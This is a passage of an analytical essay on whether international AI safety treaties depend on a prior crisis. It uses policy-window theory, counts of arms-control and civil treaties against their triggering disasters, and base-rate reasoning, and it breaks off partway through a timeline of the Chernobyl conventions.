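# Whether AI safety agreements depend on a crisis, and how fast urgency fades

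## What counts as a crisis, a window and a binding agreement

In an international agreement on AI safety, governments commit to one another to follow rules that limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. The rules might forbid letting an AI system control the launch of nuclear weapons, or require companies to let outside inspectors test a powerful model before its release. Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to accept such rules only after a disaster or a close call. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home, and that China cannot accept checks that give third parties access to its companies' models and training methods. They expect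 a crisis to shorten the time for decisions and weaken the actors who can block them.

Whether this expectation is right affects what governments and campaigners should do over the next few years. If agreements need a crisis, diplomats who seek signatures today will probably fail, and they would do better to prepare draft texts and inspection methods for a later opening. But if agreements are possible without one, waiting wastes years in which a treaty could have been signed and lets the harm happen first. It is also possible that a crisis comes and no agreement follows.

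### Two claims that sound alike

Saying that a crisis is necessary for an agreement means that no agreement happens without one, while saying that a crisis is sufficient means that an agreement always follows. People who argue that a crisis is necessary often go on to claim that it is sufficient, though either claim can be true while the other is false. The counts below describe fictional worlds, each with 100 dangers that governments could in principle regulate by treaty.

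| | World A: agreement | World A: no agreement | World B: agreement | World B: no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 10 | 30 | 10 | 0 |
| No crisis | 0 | 60 | 30 | 60 |

In World A, all ten agreements followed a crisis, so a crisis was necessary for an agreement. But 40 of the dangers produced a crisis, and only 10 of those crises led to an agreement, so the chance of an agreement after a crisis was 25 percent. In World B, every crisis led to an agreement, but 30 of the 40 agreements came without a crisis.

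Bayes's rule ties the two proportions together. Writing P(x | y) for the probability of x given y:

P(agreement | crisis) = P(crisis | agreement) × P(agreement) / P(crisis)

For World A this gives 1 × 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. When crises are much more common than agreements, most crises don't produce an agreement, even if a crisis is necessary for every agreement. Someone who studies only successful treaties will find a crisis behind all ten and miss the thirty crises that faded without a treaty.

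If crises had struck 95 of the 100 dangers, about 95 percent of agreements would follow a crisis even if crises had no effect. A forecaster therefore compares the rate of agreement among dangers that had a crisis with the rate among those that did not. This comparison is also useful when there are exceptions. If one of World A's ten agreements had come in calm times, the rates would be 9 in 40 (22.5 percent) with a crisis and 1 in 60 (1.7 percent) without one. A crisis would then not be strictly necessary for agreement, but the advice to a diplomat would hardly change.

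Wilkinson and colleagues hold something close to the World A view. They write that durable regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone", and that "Not every crisis produces governance change". Their case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Because this sample excludes agreements reached in calm times, it can show that crises differ in what they lead to, but not that agreements need a crisis.

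### How a window opens and closes

Political scientists have studied the domestic version of this problem for half a century. In a 1984 book based on interviews with people in US health and transport policy, John Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. The problem stream consists of the problems competing for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposed solutions, many of them older than the problems they are eventually attached to. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of parties and pressure from interest groups. A policy window opens for a limited time when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs try to join the three before the window closes.

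The USA Patriot Act, which widened police and intelligence powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is an example. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, points out that many if not most of its provisions had been on the wish list of the American right for years. The attacks supplied the problem and the political mood for a solution that already existed. Congress passed the act well before the government set up its commission of inquiry, which came more than a year after the attacks. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) conclude more generally that advocates may have to work out solutions in advance, since attention often moves to another problem before anyone can consider options from scratch. They add that most windows close before anyone uses them.

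Researchers have applied Kingdon's scheme far beyond Washington. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count 334 articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and report recent attempts to extend it to international bodies, especially the European Union. They also acknowledge the criticism that researchers use its key terms loosely and inconsistently. A treaty needs favourable politics in many capitals at once, so an international window ought to be rarer and narrower than a domestic one.

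Thomas Birkland made one element of the scheme, the focusing event, measurable. His 1997 definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), covers an event that is sudden and relatively rare, that does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and that falls on a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at virtually the same time. The standard case is the Exxon Valdez tanker spill off Alaska in 1989. Pictures of oiled animals in a wilderness reached television audiences almost at once, and the spill broke a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. But a single event is often not enough. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues cite research in which windows opened as experience of a problem accumulated, and Kingdon found that his transport experts brought up air accidents only after two dramatic crashes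 close together, in 1978 and 1979.

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) explains why windows close by describing a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". At first, only specialists worry about a bad condition. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that the problem can be solved quickly. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and that the problem often arises from arrangements that benefit many of them. Interest then declines as people grow discouraged or bored and a newer issue arrives. The last stage is a long period of low attention with occasional revivals of interest. Institutions created while interest is high can survive its decline. Downs's example is the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government created early in its "War on Poverty". It was still running programmes in 1972, after poverty had faded as a public issue, but with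 far less money than the task required.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this by coding 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where a comparison was possible, activity was on average 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. This means that government attention falls after a peak, but not to its earlier level. Because the data are grouped by decade, they cannot be used to estimate how many months of urgency a negotiator can expect.

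The cycle suggests that opponents of a policy gain from delay. Birkland describes advocates hurrying to attach their solution to an event while the alarm lasts, and opponents trying to delay action until discussion turns to costs. International negotiation is slow even when nobody is trying to delay it.

### From mandate to implementation

People who disagree about how quickly a crisis "led to a treaty" are often measuring to different stages of the agreement. The mandate is governments' formal decision to start negotiating. Adoption is when the negotiators settle the form and content of the text. States can then sign, but signing usually doesn't yet bind them to the treaty. According to the *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, a state that signs subject to ratification expresses its willingness to continue the process and must not defeat the treaty's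 purpose in the meantime. Entry into force comes when enough states have ratified, and the treaty then binds those states. Implementation is everything after that, such as national laws, budgets and inspections, and has no single date.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which sets the rules for making treaties, is a good example because its dates are clear. The General Assembly convened the conference by a resolution of 5 December 1966. The conference met in two sessions, in the springs of 1968 and 1969, and adopted the text on 22 May 1969. The convention entered into force on 27 January 1980. Adoption came a little over 29 months after the mandate, and entry into force took another 128 months, about four fifths of the total. No disaster prompted the convention, so its pace isn't evidence about crises, but it shows how much the measured time can depend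 on whether one counts to adoption or to entry into force. Urgency that lasts two years could carry a text to adoption and still fade long before the text binds anyone.

The intention behind such a text makes it a treaty. *Key definitions* (2022), from the Samoa Ombudsman, sets out the Vienna Convention's four-part test: the parties must intend to create legal rights and duties, they must be states or international organisations with the power to make treaties, international law must govern the instrument, and it must be in writing. A binding agreement obliges only the states that join.

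Soft law means international standards and declarations without legal force. It can still matter a great deal, because states may write it into national law, as many have done with Basel III, the bank capital standards that followed the financial crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues list three crises that improved governance: Chernobyl, the financial crisis and WannaCry. Only Chernobyl, the 1986 reactor explosion, produced binding conventions, so it is the only success of the three if the test is a treaty rather than governance of any kind. The financial crisis led to Basel III and a coordinating board, and WannaCry led to stronger national agencies and clearer norms of conduct.

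### Three kinds of trigger

"Crisis" has to be defined just as carefully, because it covers at least three kinds of event. Anyone waiting for a crisis would need to do very different things depending on which kind they expect.

| Kind of trigger | What has happened by the time governments respond | Past example | What it might look like with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual mass harm | People by the thousand have died, fallen ill, or lost their homes or livelihoods for good, or the environment has suffered on a like scale | Chernobyl, 1986 | An AI-run attack shuts down hospitals and power for weeks |
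| Near miss | A dangerous course of events began and stopped short of mass harm | Cuban missile crisis, 1962 | Operators halt the same attack an hour before the blackout |
| Demonstration of danger | A test or discovery makes the harm credible while no disaster is under way | Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | A model plans and carries out the attack in a closed laboratory test |

Any of these can be a warning shot, meaning an event that makes a larger future danger credible without itself being the catastrophe. People disagree about whether AI warning shots will come and whether they would help. The claim that agreements need a crisis means something different for each row of the table. If only mass harm counts as a crisis, campaigners can do little except prepare until it happens. If a demonstration is enough, researchers can produce one on purpose before anyone is harmed. A wider definition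 also makes the claim easier to satisfy, because almost any treaty followed some alarming report.

People can also interpret a near miss in opposite ways. In 1979, part of a reactor's fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and by all accounts nobody died. Opponents of nuclear power saw a disaster barely avoided, while the industry told Congress that the layered safety systems had worked. Birkland found that the nuclear industry was much more willing to appear at hearings about the accident than the oil industry was after the Exxon Valdez spill.

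A subtler mistake is to define the trigger by its result. Birkland calls his theory "entirely retrodictive" because nobody can know how much attention an event will command until its effects are visible, so he speaks only of *potential* focusing events. Kingdon's original account was looser still, and counted a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's personal experience, so a historian could find a trigger behind any law. If "crisis" means "whatever made governments act", then every agreement had a crisis and every crisis led to action, by definition. No evidence could count against either claim, and neither would help us assess an event that happened last week. The same mistake is possible with "window". Cairney and Zahariadis can say that most windows close unused only if they can identify a window without relying on the reform that followed.

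Specialists disagree about whether COVID-19 was a focusing event. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues argue that it was not one in the classic sense, because it spread over the whole world, was not sudden and did not surprise experts. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* treats it as a prime example. Classifying events by harm avoids this disagreement. The pandemic killed millions, so it counts as actual mass harm regardless of what governments did next.

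A study can avoid this circularity by classifying each event by facts that were available when it happened, and by listing the events before looking up what followed them, so that the ones that led nowhere stay on the list. It must also fix the time limit beforehand. Birkland looked for effects in the two years after an event. That suits congressional hearings but would be too short for many treaties, which may need more than two years just to get from mandate to adoption. A thirty-year limit would be too long, because most dangerous technologies have some accident in any thirty-year stretch, so nearly every treaty would seem to have followed a crisis.

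## Counting how many agreements followed a disaster

People who have negotiated arms control treaties tend to think that disaster comes first. Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*, interviewed 21 negotiators, diplomats and other experts, studied ten treaties closely, and concluded that "disaster or direct/imminent threat must come first". A count needs a stricter rule, because nuclear war has been an imminent threat since the 1950s and every nuclear treaty would therefore qualify, whether or not anything had just happened.

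### The rule and the table

The count covers binding treaties among many states, open to states in more than one region, that restrict a dangerous technology or activity or deal with the harm it can do. Texts on one subject from one conference share a row. Later versions under the same title get no row, and a supplement gets one only if it bans something that its parent treaty allowed.

The first sixteen rows are weapons treaties from the United Nations' *Disarmament Treaties Database*, excluding regional treaties and treaties on the arms trade in general. The blinding laser protocol has its own row because it added a new ban to an older convention. There is no comparable list for civil dangers, so the last nine rows are examples chosen by judgement from shipping, aviation, nuclear power, the atmosphere, health and AI.

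An event counts as a trigger if it happened in the ten years before the treaty's adoption, involved the same technology or activity, and is linked to the treaty in the text, the negotiating record or the usual histories. There are two labels in addition to the three kinds of trigger already described. A "smaller disaster" killed hundreds of people rather than thousands, or did damage on that scale. "Continuing harm" means mass harm spread over decades, with no single event from which to measure a lag. Lags are measured in completed months. They run from the event, the end of a war, or the World Health Organization's declaration of an emergency to the treaty's adoption or, for texts that passed through the UN General Assembly, to the opening for signature.

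| Agreement | Trigger | Kind of trigger | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, 1925 | Gas attacks in the First World War | Mass harm | 79 |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | None | None | – |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Cuban missile crisis | Near miss | 9 |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | None | None | – |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | China's first nuclear test | Demonstration | 44 |
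| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | None | None | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | None | None | – |
| Environmental modification convention, 1977 | Exposure of US cloud seeding in Indochina | Demonstration | about 36 |
| Moon Agreement, 1979 | None | None | – |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, 1980 | Napalm and mines in the Vietnam War | Mass harm | 65 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq war | Mass harm | 52 |
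| Blinding laser protocol, 1995 | None | None | – |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | None | None | – |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Decades of civilian casualties | Continuing harm | – |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Decades of civilian casualties | Continuing harm | – |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | None | None | – |
| Safety of Life at Sea, 1914 | *Titanic* | Mass harm | 21 |
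| Tokyo Convention on offences aboard aircraft, 1963 | None | None | – |
| Oil spill intervention and liability conventions, 1969 | *Torrey Canyon* | Mass harm | 32 |
| Ship pollution convention (MARPOL), 1973 | *Torrey Canyon* | Mass harm | 79 |
| Nuclear accident conventions, 1986 | Chernobyl | Mass harm | 5 |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Discovery of the ozone hole | Demonstration | 28 |
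| Plastic explosives convention, 1991 | Lockerbie bombing | Smaller disaster | 26 |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 | None | None | – |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | Mass harm | 63 |

The share that followed a crisis nearly doubles as the definition widens.

| What counts as a crisis | All 25 | 16 weapons treaties | 9 civil treaties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm from a datable event | 8 (32%) | 3 (19%) | 5 (56%) |
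| The same, plus smaller disasters, near misses and demonstrations | 13 (52%) | 6 (38%) | 7 (78%) |
| The same, plus continuing harm | 15 (60%) | 8 (50%) | 7 (78%) |

The time limit matters about as much. If it is five years instead of ten, the number of treaties that followed mass harm drops to 4 of 25 (16 percent) and the second row drops to 9 of 25 (36 percent), because the Geneva Protocol, the 1980 convention, MARPOL and the Pandemic Agreement all took more than five years. In every version of the count, at least ten treaties had no trigger, which is enough to reject the claim that a crisis is strictly necessary. Finding out whether a crisis helped the others requires looking at how particular events led to particular texts.

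### Ships, oil and aircraft

The *Titanic* sank on 15 April 1912, killing about 1,500 people. According to The National Archives' *The Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS)*, delegates from 13 countries met in London from November 1913 to 20 January 1914 and produced a text of 73 articles. Lord Mersey, who had led the British inquiry into the sinking, headed the British delegation. Many of the rules addressed what had gone wrong that night. Ships had to have lifeboat places for everyone aboard and hold regular drills, larger ships had to keep a continuous radio watch, and an international patrol was to warn of icebergs.

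Then the First World War broke out. Only Britain, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden ratified the convention, all in the last two days of 1914, and Britain reserved the right to delay enforcing parts of it until the war ended. It is unclear whether the convention ever took effect. UK Parliament's *Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea* lists it as in force from 1 July 1915, but *History of life-saving appliances requirements*, from the UN's shipping agency, the IMO, reports that the war prevented it from coming into force. Governments adopted a second version in 1929, seventeen years after the sinking.

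Agreements on oil pollution took longer. On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon*, carrying nearly 120,000 tons of crude, ran onto a reef between the Isles of Scilly and Land's End. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the oil, although it was unclear whether a coastal state had the right to interfere with a foreign ship on the high seas. There was also no international convention on who should pay for the damage. Governments addressed both problems at a conference in Brussels in November 1969. They adopted one convention that let coastal states act against ships that threatened them with serious pollution, and another that made shipowners liable for pollution damage.

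The 1969 conference could move quickly partly because others had already prepared drafts. Comité Maritime International (2013), an association of maritime lawyers, recalls that delegates had both its draft and one from IMO's Legal Committee. They also considered a voluntary compensation scheme that the oil and shipping industries had set up. IMO had created the Legal Committee to deal with the *Torrey Canyon* and soon made it permanent, so it is another institution that outlasted the alarm that created it. A second treaty in 1971 set up a fund, paid for by oil importers, for damage beyond the shipowner's liability.

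MARPOL, the convention meant to prevent pollution, required much more of shipowners and progressed far more slowly. Governments adopted it in November 1973, but more than four years later it still had too few ratifications to take effect. UN Atlas of the Oceans' *MARPOL Convention* recounts that governments responded to a run of tanker accidents in 1976 and 1977 by holding a conference on tanker safety in February 1978. The conference adopted a protocol that absorbed the stalled convention, so that states could join both at once. The combined treaty entered into force on 2 October 1983, more than sixteen years after the *Torrey Canyon* ran aground. Crediting MARPOL to the *Torrey Canyon* alone leaves out the later accidents, without which the convention might never have taken effect.

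The best-documented chain from event to treaty begins at Lockerbie. On 21 December 1988 a bomb made with plastic explosive destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over the Scottish town and killed 270 people. Plastic explosives give off very little vapour, which makes them hard for sniffer dogs and machines to find. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (2010) gives the sequence:

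- February 1989: the council of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, urged states to speed up research that was already under way.
- June 1989: the UN Security Council asked ICAO to work harder on a regime for marking explosives, and ICAO's council made a new treaty a priority for its lawyers.
- January 1990: a subcommittee wrote a draft in eleven days.
- April 1990: ICAO's Legal Committee finished its version.
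- 1 March 1991: a conference in Montreal adopted the convention by consensus.

The mandate came about six months after the first bombing, and the treaty was adopted 26 months after it. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in UNODC's *Plastic Explosives Convention*, cites the Security Council's resolution and an "urgent need", so the connection wasn't drawn only in hindsight. A second bombing, of a French airliner over Niger in September 1989, kept attention on the danger while lawyers worked on the treaty.

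It also helped that governments asked for little. Manufacturers had to add one of four detectable chemicals, and only sixteen states have declared themselves producers. The three-year deadline for using up or destroying unmarked stocks did not apply to the military and police. Even so, the convention entered into force only in June 1998, more than seven years after adoption, and ICAO's members were still urging one another to ratify it after the attacks of 11 September 2001. ICAO's *Preliminary Report Role IETC* (2025) records that by 2020 some members had begun to doubt whether the expert commission created by the convention was still needed.

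### Treaties that came without a disaster

The Antarctic Treaty set aside a territorial dispute before it led to war. Seven states claimed parts of the continent, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. But twelve countries had just worked there together during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme of 1957–58. Their scientists wanted to stay, and no country had costly bases to dismantle. The United States proposed making the arrangement permanent, and after more than a year of preparatory talks, the twelve signed the treaty on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions and lets each of the original parties inspect any station at any time. It doesn't settle sovereignty. No state gives up its claim, and nothing done while the treaty lasts can strengthen or weaken one.

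In the Outer Space Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to put no nuclear weapons in orbit and no military bases on the Moon. They had already accepted most of this in 1963, when the UN General Assembly passed a resolution against weapons of mass destruction in orbit. They put forward drafts in June 1966 and opened the treaty for signature in January 1967. A bomb in orbit was harder to aim and control than a missile on the ground, and neither side had put one there. The treaty did not restrict the missiles both relied on, although these pass through space on the way to their targets.

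The Seabed Treaty applied the same bargain to a place that mattered even less. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, warned that technology would soon open the ocean floor to military use. The Soviet Union then proposed to demilitarise the seabed altogether, while the United States wanted to ban only nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The American version prevailed in 1971 and applies only beyond twelve miles from the coast. Both navies kept their missile submarines, which can move and hide, and gave up fixed launchers they had little reason to build.

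The 1977 convention on environmental modification only partly belongs with these preventive treaties, though writers usually list it with them. From 1967 to 1972, the United States seeded clouds over Indochina to lengthen the monsoon and wash out supply routes. Journalists exposed the programme, and the Senate published testimony on it in May 1974. The Soviet Union proposed a ban that year, and the two superpowers submitted identical drafts in 1975. The cloud seeding caused no known mass harm and its military results were hard to detect, so it counts as a demonstration rather than a disaster. The convention bans only hostile uses with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects".

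The blinding laser protocol of October 1995 is the clearest of the five cases. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed the issue since the late 1980s, before any army had used such a weapon on a large scale. The protocol bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness but lets armies use lasers for range-finding and guiding bombs, the uses they cared about. Bennett treats it as the leading exception to his rule that arms control is reactive, and thinks such exceptions occur only with weapons "of questionable military utility in the first place".

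The defence analyst Paul Scharre gives a slightly different reason in a chapter excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. He argues that when no one has a weapon yet, its usefulness is uncertain, and states may prefer a ban to the risk of an arms race. But he also warns that states often don't grasp how terrible a weapon is until they see it on a battlefield. If a weapon has to be useless for states to ban it in advance, few preventive treaties are possible, but if states only have to be unsure of its value, negotiating early has an advantage that disappears once armies have bought the weapon and trained with it. We can't tell from the five cases which explanation is right, because in all of them the weapon's value was uncertain at the time and turned out to be low.

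States can agree on a treaty without a disaster for reasons other than the low military value of what it restricts. *Analysis of the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives* (Tswanya, 1991) traces the Tokyo Convention of 1963 to a gap in the law. In a case that reached a US court in 1950, two passengers had fought on an aircraft over the high seas, and so many others crowded to the back to watch that the pilot had trouble keeping the plane balanced. The court could not punish the two men because no American law covered such an act there. Every airline and government gained from closing a gap like that, and they had to give up almost nothing to do it.

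### The Alva Myrdal Centre's 128 agreements

Twenty-five treaties is a small sample. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden has a much larger database, which covers arms control agreements since 1817. A team led by the political scientist Magnus Öberg released it in June 2024 and extended it in June 2025. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes the database's purpose as classifying what agreements contain, so that researchers can compare them and find trends. In April 2026, about 60 specialists and students spent two days looking in it for lessons for AI.

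Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels by how compliance is checked. At the first level, an independent body verifies what states do. At the second, states report on themselves, and at the third, they can only raise concerns with one another. The fourth level, with no oversight, is the largest, with nearly 40 percent of the agreements. (The paper's heading refers to 40 percent of "regulated weapons", but the figure is a share of agreements.) States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

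A second team, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), used the same collection in *Signed but Not Sealed* to study the gap between signing and ratifying. They put it at 27 percent for the Outer Space Treaty and 28 percent for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. They tested whether intrusive verification, compliance procedures or the number of parties explained the gap, and found no statistically significant relationship. They suspect domestic politics, based on other literature and single cases rather than the data. The count above is therefore lenient in treating adoption as the end point, since some states sign without ratifying. They also note that the 128 include the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which its parties deliberately made non-binding.

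Neither team compared agreements that followed a disaster with agreements that did not. Schwab, another participant, used the phrase "trigger mechanisms" in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* for a feature of a treaty's design, not for an event that came before it. Wan and colleagues theorize that verified agreements need "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", which they infer from the shape of the curve. Several of Bennett's interviewees disagreed that trust must come first. They said rivals sign because it suits them and learn to trust the arrangement once it works.

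The curve is still mildly informative. Verified arms control had its best decade after the Soviet Union collapsed, with no nuclear catastrophe beforehand. In Kingdon's terms, the politics stream changed while the problem stream stayed roughly the same. A further analysis would require adding a column to the database that records what happened in the years before each agreement.

### How far to trust the count

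Fame is the most obvious source of bias. Marine Technology News' *Disasters at Sea & Their Impact on Shipping Regulation* describes five disasters that are on "virtually everyone's list", each with its treaty, and a person choosing shipping treaties from memory will choose from that list. The two halves of the table suggest how large the effect may be: 38 percent of the weapons treaties, which came from an outside list, followed a datable crisis of some kind, compared with 78 percent of the hand-picked civil treaties. Some of the difference may be real, since an accident at sea gives every government the same problem while a new weapon gives some of them an advantage. But if the civil half is missing six routine treaties that nobody connects with a disaster, its share falls from 7 in 9 to 7 in 15, or 47 percent.

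Many treaties would also follow a disaster by chance alone, and how many depends on the time limit, meaning how long before a treaty a disaster can happen and still count. If a type of disaster happens at random once every five years on average, the chance of at least one in any ten-year period is 1 − e^(−10/5), or 86 percent. With a two-year limit, the chance is 33 percent. For disasters that happen once every twenty years on average, the chance with a ten-year limit is 39 percent. Tanker spills in the 1970s were far more frequent than that. The *Amoco Cadiz* broke up off Brittany in March 1978, one month after the conference that rescued MARPOL. If the delegates had met in April instead, historians would very probably say that the wreck led to the protocol.

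Requiring a documented link between event and treaty removes some of these coincidences, but a determined historian can find a link for most of the blank rows. For example, Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party in Antarctica in 1952. A bomb killed 44 people on an airliner over Colorado in 1955, eight years before the Tokyo Convention. An American nuclear test in space damaged several satellites in 1962. Accepting all three as triggers would raise the widest count from 15 of 25 to 18, or 72 percent. A sceptic could exclude China's nuclear test and the cloud seeding as too remote, lowering the middle count from 13 to 11, or 44 percent.

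Some negotiations were already under way before the event. Governments adopted a convention against oil discharges at sea in 1954, with no great spill to prompt them, and MARPOL later replaced it. They adopted the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol in March 1985, two months before scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. Bennett's interviewees told him that states had worked on verifying a chemical weapons ban for some thirty years before the convention. In such cases the event may have changed the treaty's date or strengthened its text without being the reason it existed. *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, by the IAEA historian Röhrlich, raises a similar objection to the best-known example. Röhrlich calls it "too simple" to say that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The first international nuclear authority took more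 than a decade to build, and Eisenhower proposed it partly to legitimise nuclear technology and to claim leadership in it.

These biases mostly push the count upwards, so 52 percent probably overstates how often an agreement depended on a crisis. The true share seems more likely to be between a quarter and a half, and nearer half for civil dangers. This range is a judgement, and a reader who thinks the *Torrey Canyon* only sped up a treaty that was already coming would choose a lower one.

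Recoding the treaties would still leave a sample made up only of successes. Bennett picked his ten treaties from 35 partly because they had worked. He tried to add failed initiatives, but his interviewees, though sure there had been plenty, couldn't identify them precisely enough to study. For weapons, a better starting point is the political scientist Sarah Kreps's dataset in *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*. It covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. Matching both failed and successful proposals to earlier crises would show whether a crisis improves a proposal's chances.

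## Checking which disasters led to an agreement

Estimating how likely a treaty is after a disaster requires a second count that starts from disasters, chosen for their severity rather than their fame. The count of treaties isn't enough because it leaves out the disasters that didn't lead to one.

### Fourteen disasters since 1960

The events below each killed at least 1,000 people, drove at least 100,000 from their homes, spilled at least 100,000 tons of oil near a coast, or did billions of dollars of damage in many countries. The list excludes wars, storms and earthquakes. It includes at most two events from any one field because many more qualify.

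An agreement counts if it meets the treaty count's rules, the standard histories link it to the disaster, and governments adopted it within 60 months. A disaster counts as cross-border if it did serious harm in several countries or came from a source under another state's control.

| Disaster | Scale of harm | Crossed borders | New binding agreement within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vajont dam, Italy, 1963 | About 2,000 dead | No | No |
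| *Torrey Canyon* spill, 1967 | Nearly 120,000 tons of oil | Yes | Yes: two conventions, 32 months |
| Banqiao dam failures, China, 1975 | At least 26,000 dead | No | No |
| *Amoco Cadiz* spill, France, 1978 | Over 220,000 tons of oil | Yes | No: non-binding memorandum on ship inspections |
| Bhopal gas leak, India, 1984 | Thousands dead | No | No: first treaty after 66 months |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Over 100,000 evacuated | Yes | Yes: two conventions, 5 months |
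| *Doña Paz* ferry, Philippines, 1987 | Over 4,000 dead | No | No |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | Nearly 3,000 dead | Yes | Yes: protocols on terrorism at sea, 49 months |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Trillions of dollars | Yes | No: soft law |
| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | Over 160,000 displaced | No | No: declaration after 46 months |
| Rana Plaza factory collapse, Bangladesh, 2013 | Over 1,100 dead | No | No: accord between companies and unions |
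| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Over 11,000 dead | Yes | No |
| WannaCry cyberattack, 2017 | About $8 billion | Yes | No |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Over 7 million dead | Yes | No: treaty after 63 months |

Three of the fourteen led to an agreement in time, or 21 percent. With so few cases, the raw share is a poor forecast. If none of the fourteen had succeeded, it would be zero, which would mean that a treaty after the next disaster is impossible, and fourteen cases can't establish that. The usual remedy is Laplace's rule of succession. Suppose that before looking at any cases we thought every success rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After k successes in n cases, the probability that the next case succeeds is then:

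(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The effect is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Here it gives 4/16, or 25 percent. With no successes, it would have given 1/16, or 6 percent. Under the same assumption, there is a 90 percent probability that the true rate is between about 10 and 44 percent. This wide range reflects only the chance variation in a small sample. Disputes about the coding add further uncertainty.

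| Coding | Successes | Raw share | (k+1)/(n+2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 3 of 14 | 21% | 25% |
| Not counting the protocols on terrorism at sea | 2 of 14 | 14% | 19% |
| Crediting the 1982 law of the sea convention to the *Amoco Cadiz* | 4 of 14 | 29% | 31% |
| Ten-year limit instead of five | 5 of 14 | 36% | 38% |

The second row is for readers who think that an attack with aircraft should count only if it led to a treaty about aircraft, which took until 2010. The third row concerns the wreck, which France used to press for stronger rights for coastal states, but talks on those rights had been going on since 1973. The fourth row adds Bhopal and COVID-19, whose treaties missed the five-year limit by six months and three months respectively.

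The 21 percent share also depends on which disasters are listed. The *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 37,000 tons of oil, too little for this list, yet governments adopted a convention on preparing for oil spills twenty months later. But a complete list would add many more burst dams, sunken ferries and exploding factories, few of which led to treaties, so the share would probably be lower.

### Three accidents, one agency

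Nuclear power comes closest to a controlled comparison because three major accidents happened in the same industry, and governments could turn to the same body, the IAEA, after each one.

Mechanical failures and operators' mistakes caused the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. The Option Space, a newsletter on AI geopolitics, describes the aftermath in a study of whether warning shots lead to international agreements. About 140,000 people left the area, though the plant released negligible radiation. The US regulator reformed operator training and emergency planning, and the US nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect its plants and compare their performance. Other governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules.

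Fischer, who wrote the IAEA's official history, records that the agency's Director General, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two international conventions, one on prompt notification of a nuclear accident and one on mutual assistance. The Board of Governors, through which member states run the agency, rejected both because it thought guidelines would be enough. France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that safety was a national responsibility. Governments did accept voluntary reviews. From 1982, a state could invite about eight experts to spend three weeks at a plant and make recommendations, which the state was free to ignore.

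Seven years after Three Mile Island, the same two proposals became treaties in five months. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) gives the dates of the drafting, and the other dates come from the agency's histories:

- 26 April 1986: a reactor at Chernobyl exploded.
- 28 April: workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, and only then did Moscow acknowledge an accident.
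- 21 May: the Board ordered the drafting of two conventions.
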